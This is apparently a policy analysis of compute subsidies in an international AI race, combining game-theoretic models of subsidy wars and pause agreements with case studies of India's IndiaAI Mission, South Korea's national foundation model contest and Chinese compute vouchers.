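1. One government commits itself to paying part of its firm's research bill before either firm has chosen its budget.
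2. The firm will now do more research, and its foreign rival knows this.
3. The rival expects to sell less, so research is worth less to it and it cuts back.
4. The home firm takes over some of the rival's sales. Its extra profit exceeds the subsidy, so the country gains.

A firm cannot make its rival cut back just by announcing a bigger budget, because the rival would not believe a promise that was unprofitable to keep. A government subsidy makes the promise believable. But the other government has the same reason to subsidise, and if both do, neither firm makes the other cut back. Both countries would then be better off if both stopped, but each would lose by stopping alone.

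The same thing can happen in an AI race. Suppose two states have one developer each, and winning safely is worth 10 to the winner's state. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. A subsidy costs 1. The risk of disaster is 10% if neither state subsidises, 15% if one does and 20% if both do. A subsidised developer beats an unsubsidised one 70% of the time. If both or neither are subsidised, each wins half the time.

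| Who subsidises | Payoff to the home state | Payoff to the rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.90 × 10 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Home state only | 0.7 × 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 4.95 | 0.3 × 0.85 × 10 = 2.55 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.80 × 10 − 1 = 3 | 3 |

If the rival does not subsidise, the home state gets 4.95 by subsidising and 4.5 by not subsidising. If the rival subsidises, the home state gets 3 by subsidising and 2.55 by not subsidising. Each state therefore subsidises regardless of what the other does, and each ends up with 3 instead of the 4.5 it would get if neither did. Two-thirds of that loss is the cost of the subsidy and the rest is the extra risk. Countries outside the race have no chance of the prize but face twice the risk they would without the subsidies. In an export market, by contrast, foreign customers usually gain from a subsidy war because prices fall.

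The result depends on how far a subsidy shifts the odds. With these costs and risks, the state gains only if the subsidised developer wins more than 65% of the time. In the 2023 model with β = 0.5, a developer that spends as much on performance as its rival would need a discount of about 70% to reach that win rate. Half-price compute would give it only a 59% chance of winning, and the state would then gain only if the programme cost less than about 0.5.

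In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states that give up safety for performance in a race for a dangerous military technology. They find that such races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A subsidy is also most tempting when a small lead matters this much.

The example assumes that cheaper compute raises the risk, which the 2023 and 2026 models predict only under some conditions. But even if the two subsidies removed the risk, each state would get 4, less than the 4.5 it gets when neither subsidises. The two states gain from subsidising together only if the prize grows. At a 20% risk, it would have to rise from 10 to more than 13.75.

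Two states that subsidise at once can both gain, since subsidies can create wealth as well as move it. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) simulates industrial subsidies in general, with no race for a prize and no risk of disaster. When only the United States and China can change their subsidies, American welfare rises by 1.28% and Chinese welfare by 3.31%, while the European Union, Japan and India each lose 0.5–0.6%. When every economy can subsidise, all of them gain. So the case against a compute subsidy war rests more on the contest for a single prize and the risk of disaster than on subsidies themselves.

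In a sold-out market, two subsidies may only raise the price of the same chips. The risk then stays at 10%, and each state gets 3.5.

A state with several developers has less to gain from subsidising compute. *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990) models a research race whose winner takes the whole export market. In the model, a government has a reason to subsidise its firms' research against foreign rivals, but if it has more than one firm, it also has a reason to tax that research, because its firms take profits from each other.

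Suppose three equal developers race, two of them in the home country, and a subsidy doubles the performance of one home developer. Its chance of winning rises from 33% to 50%, but half of that gain comes from the other home developer, so the country's total chance rises only from 67% to 75%. If the country had only one developer and the other two were foreign, the same subsidy would raise its chance by the full 17 points. On this argument, the United States, with several frontier developers, has a weaker case for subsidies than a country with only one.

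### Raising the price alone

Suppose one state taxes compute until its developer pays double and buys half as much, while the other does nothing. With β = 0.5, the developer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 41%. The state keeps the tax revenue, so the tax costs it nothing. Even if the risk of disaster falls from 10% to 5%, the taxing state's payoff drops from 4.5 to 3.9, while its rival's rises to 5.6. The developer might also train its models in data centres abroad, where its government could neither tax nor inspect them.

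So far, a state loses only the prize in a disaster. If each state also loses an amount *L*, it gains from the tax when *L* is above about 11, slightly more than the value of the prize. In the subsidy example, each state would choose to stop subsidising once *L* exceeded 9.

A leading country can also show some restraint without immediately losing its lead, because its rival needs time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much in a scenario where the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes and must rely increasingly on its own slower research. The leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it keeps at least 0.86% of its compute in capability research. If it keeps only 0.06%, the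 share that minimised the danger among three domestic laboratories, the follower overtakes it after 13.6 months.

A follower that subsidises compute catches up sooner. If it had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

Rules that make a country's own developers safer can make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the chance of its own developers causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but raises the global chance to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly at the end, when AI is most capable, and lets the follower's less careful programme catch up. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, cuts the global chance to 29%. These numbers assume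 that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

### When a state gains by pausing

The usual argument against restraint is that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, as in the subsidy example. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this holds only while states think a catastrophe would be fairly minor. In their model, two states either race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economic work, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

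When two level states both race and the loser gets nothing, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of winning drops to 18% under the model's main settings, but the risk falls only to about 12% because the racing state will probably win. Pausing therefore lowers the risk by less than three percentage points, which is worthwhile for the pausing state only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

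A state with a lead gets more safety for a smaller sacrifice. The table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to give the cost of catastrophe above which each state prefers to pause. With the gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
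| Ahead by 0.2 | Always | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the two states are level, both race if the cost is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do what the other does, so either a joint pause or a joint race can last, and diplomacy could settle which one happens. Above 8.9, both pause without any agreement. When one state leads by 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races if the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, the leader's pause is enough to make the laggard pause too.

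Two other changes make restraint easier. If the losing state still gets 30% of the benefit, evenly matched states pause together at a cost of 0.8 and pause alone at 5.9. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead, lowers the cost at which a state may pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

*C* is a government's opinion, which nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates have been rising, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. But founding a safety institute is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a lead, so it does not show that a government would give up much for restraint. The 15% risk is also a judgment, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, a state that pauses can still win without any risk, which makes pausing look better than it would if the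 state really stopped work. The model also treats each state as one actor, although Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the national interest.

Companies may be slower than states to show restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that count only their own profits, and finds that they can race permanently if the risk is low but not if it is high enough. The firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else, as a government should.

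### Sharing technology instead of subsidising

Cooperation can remove the reason for a subsidy. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation for technology-based economic development, *Research Joint Ventures, Licensing, and Industrial Policy* reconsiders Spencer and Brander's argument. It finds that if the firms may license their inventions to each other and pool their research, they do, and extra research no longer gives either country a strategic advantage. Licensing can divide profits, but it cannot easily divide the military supremacy that a state may expect from AI.

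In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain that accepts one state's lead. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up research on the most dangerous technology.

In their model, two states collect AI discoveries one at a time. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, and the state that makes it gains in every later period while the other loses. Under the deal, the leader passes on one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and the race resumes. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

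If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough for a distant laggard to keep racing, the deal works only when the gap is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, it would rather try to overtake. At three or more, it is so unlikely to win that the leader would stop sharing. High stakes help here because they make the leader fear a race more. When Stafford and Trager made losing only a quarter as bad, the deal failed at every gap.

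Subsidies change the gap between the leader and the laggard. A laggard's compute programme could bring it close enough for the leader to want a deal, or so close that the laggard no longer wants one.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. While the leader pays, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before that point, so the leader never offers the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

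Offering a foreign rival cheap time on the leader's machines would probably have the same weakness as offering it cash. The rival would benefit from the compute, but its own knowledge would fall behind, and the leader could cut off access later.

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States that could have built them objected, and the final treaty promised those states access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most suppliers gave civilian help only to states that joined non-proliferation agreements, which is close to a government offering compute on condition of safety.

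The evidence on the treaty is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Alliances also discouraged proliferation, since protected states had less need for their own weapons.

In their model, the deal can hold without perfect inspection. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and the deal can hold if accidents would do serious damage or the decisive discovery is far off. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

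### How growing compute shortens an agreement

A joint pause would let both countries continue safety research without either losing ground. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

The United States and China are far from such a pause. In October 2026, President Trump rejected proposals to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

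The main obstacle to a joint pause is secret research. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors discover the secret programme early enough, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A country that knew this would comply, even though about two in three secret programmes would still succeed if attempted.

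Inspectors have to detect a secret programme before the follower catches up, which would take 12 months at the start of the pause. In the scenario, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though the capability gap is the same. To keep the 32% chance of detection in this shorter time, the countries have to pay for more monitoring.

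| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement each country gets 1.0, so after month 18.9 monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

Subsidies for new data centres would bring that date forward. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Closing the compute gap between the countries would also shorten the agreement. A follower that relied more on its own research, and got only 41% of its initial progress from copying, could keep to an agreement for just 2.5 months. If it also had as much compute as the leader, it could not agree at all at the assumed monitoring cost.

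Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8 and makes an agreement possible even when the follower has as much compute as the leader. Doubling the cost rules out any agreement from the start. If the two countries also verify that they are doing equal amounts of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. A two-month delay between discovering a secret programme and restarting shortens the agreement to 10.9 months.

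Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, and the dates change a lot when the stakes do. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks instead of the assumed ones, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, and restarting the race is at first too dangerous to be a believable threat. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, so cooperation becomes possible only from month 6.1, and it ends at month 10.4.

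Gan also takes the growth of compute as given, although governments can influence it. If both countries froze their stocks of chips, the follower would need somewhat more than 12 months to catch up. That time would not shrink as the pause went on, so monitoring would not become more expensive. A pause agreement would therefore last longer if it also limited subsidies for new compute. Inspectors can also count data centres more easily than they can find a secret research programme.

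## India and South Korea: subsidised chips for chosen developers

No company in India or South Korea builds models as capable as the leading American ones, so both governments are subsidising developers that are behind. India offers chips at a low hourly price to users that officials approve. South Korea lends chips to a few chosen teams and drops some teams after each round of tests.

### How the IndiaAI Mission works

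India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion, or about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar). Compute takes over 40% of the budget, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). At Epoch AI's cost estimate, that share would pay for a one-gigawatt American data centre for about three weeks.

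The government does not buy most of the chips itself. The main steps, as Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) and Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, describe them, are:

1. Private companies bid to supply chips, and the lowest hourly bid for each type of chip becomes its price in the programme.
2. Startups, researchers, universities and public agencies apply for time on the chips. Officials consider whether an applicant is eligible, how many hours it wants and how much subsidy it needs, and they look more closely at large requests.
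3. The government pays part of the bill, usually 40%, and the user pays the rest.

Fourteen companies have won bids, including Jio Platforms and Tata Communications. The first round brought in 18,693 chips, of which 12,896 were H100s. By February 2026 the pool had grown to more than 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs (another kind of AI chip), according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, PIB. The latest round should add 10,000 GPUs.

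The advertised price is ₹65 an hour, which PIB says is nearly a third of the global average. The table lists it with the winning bids and SemiAnalysis' figures for H100 rental prices.

| Price of one chip for one hour | Rupees | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rent on a one-year contract, March 2026 | 212 | 2.35 |
| H100 rent on a one-year contract, October 2025 | 153 | 1.70 |
| Lowest Indian bid for an H100 | 140 | 1.56 |
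| Average of the lowest Indian bids, all chips | 115 | 1.28 |
| Lowest H100 bid after a 40% subsidy | 84 | 0.93 |
| Advertised price | 65 | 0.72 |

The advertised price is close to ₹69, the average bid after a 40% subsidy. It therefore seems to be an average over all the chips, including weaker ones, and an H100 probably costs more. Operators had brought most of the chips into the scheme by February 2026, so they bid before much of the rise in rents. The H100 bid was only 8% below the October 2025 rent, so nearly all of the discount came from the subsidy.

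### Idle chips during a shortage

In October 2026, when chips were scarce in much of the world, a senior official told Business Standard that there was not enough demand for these GPUs in India. The government is therefore likely to encourage the operators to sell spare time to customers abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round, it will also buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out to users as they apply. Buying every hour on 10,000 chips over those five years at the average bid of ₹115 an hour would cost about ₹5,000 crore, half the mission's budget. The state, instead of the operators, would then bear the cost of idle chips.

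If cheap chips stand idle during a shortage, something other than price must be holding users back. People whom Singh interviewed mentioned several obstacles:

- Users can lease chips for only seven days at a time, which is risky for a company in the middle of adapting a model.
- Many of the chips suit running finished models better than training new ones.
- AIRAWAT, an Indian public supercomputer, has had periods of downtime, and researchers need machines they can plan around.
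- India is short of experienced AI researchers and of text in Indian languages.

The official figures for use are also small. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). On average, that is enough for each project to run four or five chips for a year. A pool of 38,000 chips could supply 333 million hours a year.

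Spending has also been low. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government had paid ₹111.85 crore (about $12 million) in subsidies by the time the pool reached 34,000 chips. That is about 1% of the mission's budget.

### Sarvam AI's grant

Sarvam AI, a startup that builds language models, received the largest allocation that Outlook Business lists, 4,096 H100s from the operator Yotta Data Services. The subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore ($11 million) of the project's ₹246.71 crore ($27 million) cost. If the ₹111.85 crore total includes this grant, Sarvam received 88% of the money.

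At ₹140 an hour, the project cost would buy 17.6 million GPU hours, enough to run all 4,096 chips for about six months. That is nearly twice the hours the minister reported for all 237 projects, so his total must leave out grants of this kind.

Outlook Business also reports, citing an unnamed person familiar with the scheme, that the state pays 100% of the compute bill for foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) and 40% for other uses. But Sarvam AI's subsidy is exactly 40% of its project cost. The remaining 60%, about $16 million, may have come from the state in another form. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government was set to acquire shares in the company through convertible instruments (finance that can turn into shares) linked to its subsidised compute. A $300 million funding round valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion,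 so $16 million would buy 1.1% of it, within the reported range of 1-2%. This explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic, but it would reconcile the 100% and 40% figures.

By August 2026 Sarvam AI had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and a product called Indus, and the government lists all three among the mission's results. In November the company announced that it would also run open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including Chinese models, for customers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, argue that a company with public support should answer for the technology it was meant to develop. They blame the government more, because they think it has picked champions without building an industry around them.

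### What Indian recipients agree to

The government has chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property, though Sarvam AI seems to be giving up a small share of the company in return for support. None of the reported terms concerns safety, and Singh does not list a safety test among the considerations for approving users. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, suggested to Singh that researchers working on safety and on Indian languages should get a basic allocation with little paperwork. That would support safety research but would not require developers to take precautions.

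India would have limited power to impose a safety rule on Sarvam AI. The company's compute discount is only $11 million, and a rule that lowered its $1.5 billion value by more than 0.7% would outweigh that. If the state paid the entire compute bill, the limit would rise to 1.8%, but the government's stake may already use up most of that. A smaller startup that cannot raise money elsewhere would probably accept stricter terms.

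### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025 to build a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The science ministry chose five teams, most of them groups of companies under one leader, and began to eliminate them in rounds. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) describes the first two rounds, and *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private company's measure of general ability.

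| Team | Standing | Index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Eliminated in January 2026 | Not in the second round |
| NC AI | Eliminated in January 2026 | Not in the second round |
| Motif Technologies | Joined after January, eliminated in August 2026 | 47 |
| Upstage | In the third round | 37 |
| SK Telecom | In the third round | 35 |
| LG AI Research | In the third round | 31 |

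For the second half of 2026, the state is giving each remaining team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from about 768. An official valued six months' rent at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to the iNews24 report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). That is about $6.80 per chip-hour, more than four times the Indian bid for an H100, although the B200 is newer and faster.

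The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, but it has already lowered its goal. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now talks of bringing the models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world, and that officials admit foreign progress has changed the competition.

### What the scores reward

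The second round was scored out of 100 points. The ministry later published the best and average scores for each part, which 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

| Part | Points available | Best score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| Tests by a state agency, the NIA | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
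| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

The NIA tests cover seven fields: safety, reliability, mathematics, knowledge, understanding long texts, Korean and following instructions. If these count equally, safety is worth about 2 points out of 100, and safety and reliability together about 4. The experts scored strategy and technology, results and plans, and the project's wider benefit. They may have given some credit for safety under these headings, since the ministry praised LG's model for its reliability and risk management.

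A team gains little by being careful about safety. A model that failed every safety question would lose about 2 points. Each point on the Artificial Analysis index was worth about a quarter of a point in the contest, so the team could make up the loss by raising its index score by nine points. The NIA tests also hardly separated the teams, because the best score was only 0.35 above the average.

Motif had the highest index score of the four, and the ministry said its model ranked tenth in the world. It still came last overall because its model did less well on usability. Motif objected and asked the ministry to publish detailed scores, but the same three teams are still in the contest.

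Other people thought the index counted for too much. An American data company had offered to raise contestants' scores on particular tests, as 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and it found no sign that the models had memorised answers. People in the industry replied that an outsider who sees only a model's output can't tell how a company trained it. A professor quoted by 서 (2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* warned that if a global index had too much weight, public money would go into climbing a foreign leaderboard.

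A government that gave safety more weight would face the same difficulty, since teams could train their models to pass the safety questions without making them safer in general. But Korea already has much of what conditional access needs. The teams want the chips, they submit their models to outside testers, and the rules bind all of them at once, so no Korean team would fall behind another by complying. In October 2026, officials were still working out the third-round scoring with the three teams, which leaves room for a larger safety score but also gives the contestants a say in the rules.

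### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

In October the government announced a separate and much larger project to build a frontier model. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies will have to match the state's money with private investment.

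Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, explained the change to reporters in an interview published as *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). He said that 1,000 GPUs per team would not be enough to keep up with frontier models, and that experts and companies agreed on concentrating resources. He called matching the richest American companies an unrealistic aim. The target is a model nearly as good as the best open Chinese ones.

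The ministry first considered giving the project to the contest's two winners. Bae told parliament that it changed course because going from about 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 could look like favouritism, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). Any company may now apply, and the state will buy a stake instead of giving a grant. Officials planned to invite applications once the National Assembly had approved the budget in December, and they are still considering giving the two finalists some advantage.

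As in India, the state would become a part-owner. That could give it more influence over safety than a grant would, because an owner can ask for information and vote on decisions for as long as it holds the shares. It could also make the state less willing to use that influence, since delays for safety tests would lower the value of its investment.

### What this does to competition at home

The discount a company gets from India's subsidy doesn't depend on how well its rivals do. In the 2023 model, developers keep spending the same amount when the price falls, so a 40% discount gets them 1.67 times as much compute. With β = 0.5, performance rises by 29%. That should raise race intensity somewhat, since each developer pushes capability further. But a discount for everyone leaves rivals in the same order, so none of them has a new reason to panic.

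The effect is probably smaller in practice. More than 60% of the startups that ask for GPUs want them to run finished models, according to a consultant whom Singh interviewed, although training still uses about 80% of the hours. The government's list of launched models includes one for speech, another for video and several for Indian languages, and their developers are not all competing for the same customers. Sahdev argues that much of the spending is wasted, because computing power gets cheaper without help and the subsidy speeds developers up by only a few years. But the H100 rents in the table rose by 38% in five months, so a startup can't count on prices falling soon, and a few years matter if the company is in a race.

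South Korea's contest gives teams an extra reward for being ahead of the others. Suppose an improvement in performance raises a team's chance of surviving the next cut by five percentage points. With chips worth 40 billion won at stake, that improvement is worth 2 billion won to the team on average, on top of any market earnings. Under the plan to give the frontier project to the two winners, the same five points would have been worth nearly 118 billion won if the winners had split the 4.7 trillion won equally. By opening that project to everyone, the government has removed much of the pressure on teams to outperform each other, whether or not it meant to.

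The teams' behaviour fits the idea that the contest speeds them up. SK Telecom increased its model from 519 billion to 688 billion parameters between rounds. A head of LG AI Research said the company had to greatly enlarge its model to compete with global leaders, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. Both companies might have done this without the contest, since foreign rivals were also scaling up. Upstage emphasised everyday use more, which the scoring also rewards.

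Korea's contest only partly follows the policy the 2026 model supports, which is to reduce the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The contest concentrates the subsidy more than the industry, because an eliminated team loses its public chips but does not have to close. Motif, which was eliminated, can still develop its model with its own money, and that model scored higher on the index than those of the three teams that stayed.

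### The distance to the frontier

There is no evidence yet that either programme changes what frontier developers do, and the amounts of compute involved make a large effect unlikely. By SemiAnalysis' ratio, 1,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, need about 2 MW, while the New Carlisle site in the US runs at 1,037 MW. If a Korean team had only its 1,000 public chips and the two were equally productive, the American site would have about 500 times the compute. With β = 0.5, it would perform 22 times better, and the Korean team would have a 4% chance of winning a race between them, so the leader could almost ignore it.

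Ten thousand chips of the same generation would cut the compute ratio to about 50 and raise the Korean chance to 12%. A 10% improvement in performance would then add one percentage point to the leader's chance of winning, compared with 0.4 points before. The frontier project is therefore the first of these programmes that could noticeably affect a leader's incentives in the model. If θ is high, the 2023 model gives a reason not to help a weaker developer in this way. But the calculation overstates Korea's chance, because the leaders have several rivals of their own size and will have grown by the time the chips are running.

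The ministry said in August that the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round. This doesn't show how much the public chips contributed, since the teams also spent their own money and nobody knows how they would have done without the contest. Six weeks later, the government was questioning its own programme. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports doubts about whether the teams' models could compete with the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

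So far, the AI race has influenced Korea's programme rather than the reverse. Korean officials cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos when explaining why their original target had become harder to reach. Bae defended the larger project by saying that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could widen greatly. A government that believes this expects to get little if others win, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that expectation makes a state less willing to hold back.

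## China: compute vouchers and cheaper electricity

China's best developers are much closer to the frontier than those of India or South Korea. Much of their public help with compute comes from cities and provinces instead of one national programme. Cities issue compute vouchers, which pay part of the rent on chips, and model vouchers, which pay part of the bill for using a finished AI model. Some provinces have also cut the price of electricity for data centres that run Chinese chips, but not for those that run foreign ones. This is a form of conditional access. The condition serves the chip industry, not safety, but a government that attached a safety rule to cheap compute would face many of the same difficulties.

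### How a compute voucher works

China's national planning agency encouraged local governments to issue vouchers after a meeting in December 2023, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, though some are much larger.

Shenzhen, the technology hub next to Hong Kong, takes applications for compute vouchers every year. The city's science and technology bureau set out the terms in a guide for applicants (深圳市科技创新局, 2025) and issued separate rules for the last step, payment (深圳市科技创新局, 2026).

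1. A company, university or research institute based in Shenzhen signs a contract to rent chips from a provider on the city's approved list. It has to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year (about $74,000).
2. It applies for a voucher worth up to 50% of the contract, or 60% if it is a company less than a year old. One applicant can get at most 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) a year.
3. Officials check the documents, publish the proposed list for comment and decide within 60 working days.
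4. The applicant pays its own share, and the provider supplies the computing.
5. The provider then claims the rest from the city, with invoices, records of the computing and interim results from the training.

On a contract of 4 million yuan, an established company would pay 2 million and a new one 1.6 million. The voucher covers training and the test runs done during it, but not serving customers. According to 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), providers need a telecoms licence, software that logs usage and at least 300 petaflops of computing power. That is roughly 300 H100s. A provider also can't have ownership ties with the voucher holder, which stops a company from renting chips to itself at an inflated price.

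Shenzhen's annual research budget limits how many vouchers it issues. In 2025 the city and its districts planned to spend 4.5 billion yuan on all AI support, including vouchers, according to 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券* (2025).

Shanghai announced a fixed total of 600 million yuan ($84 million) in compute vouchers, each covering up to 30% of the rent (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025). If every holder received the full 30%, the vouchers would support 2 billion yuan of rent. At October 2025 prices, that would rent about 18,700 H100 chips for a year. The same 2 billion yuan would pay for a one-gigawatt American data centre for about 12 days.

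Some users can get far more than 30%. Under the Chinese text of the policy, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), the city and its districts can together pay up to 100% of the rent for at most a year, with priority for young and small companies. Yicai Global (2026) reported that in July 2026 the city added subsidies of up to 40 million yuan ($5.9 million) for companies that rent compute for industrial AI.

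A company that pays nothing for its chips has little reason to use them well, so Shanghai checks how they are used. The application form from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会) has a row for each training job, with the type and number of chips, model size, amount of data, and start and end times to the second. In the sample entry, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days and uses 88% of the time it paid for. Reviewers can ask to see the original logs on the spot.

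An auditor checking safety conditions would want records like these because they would show how much computing went into each model. But they cover only the subsidised chips, and the auditor couldn't tell from a job's name whether it was for safety or capability work.

### Vouchers for using models

In July 2026 Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south of the capital, began to subsidise the use of models instead of computing time. Companies buy access through a single online platform supplied by JD Cloud, and the subsidy comes off the bill immediately. The subsidy can reach 65%, on top of a bulk discount, according to iEtown's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). In an example from 北京青年报's *北京经开区上线全国首个模型券即时补贴平台* (2026), a package worth 1,000 yuan costs as little as 350 yuan.

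Beijing E-Town plans to issue 100 million yuan ($15 million) of model and token vouchers a year, according to 东方财富网's *北京亦庄发布全市首个词元经济政策 每年发放1亿元模型、词元券* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and providers bill for. E-Town also added a subsidy of 30% of compute rent, up to 20 million yuan per company, according to 科技日报's *北京首个词元新政 最高给予5000万元* (2026).

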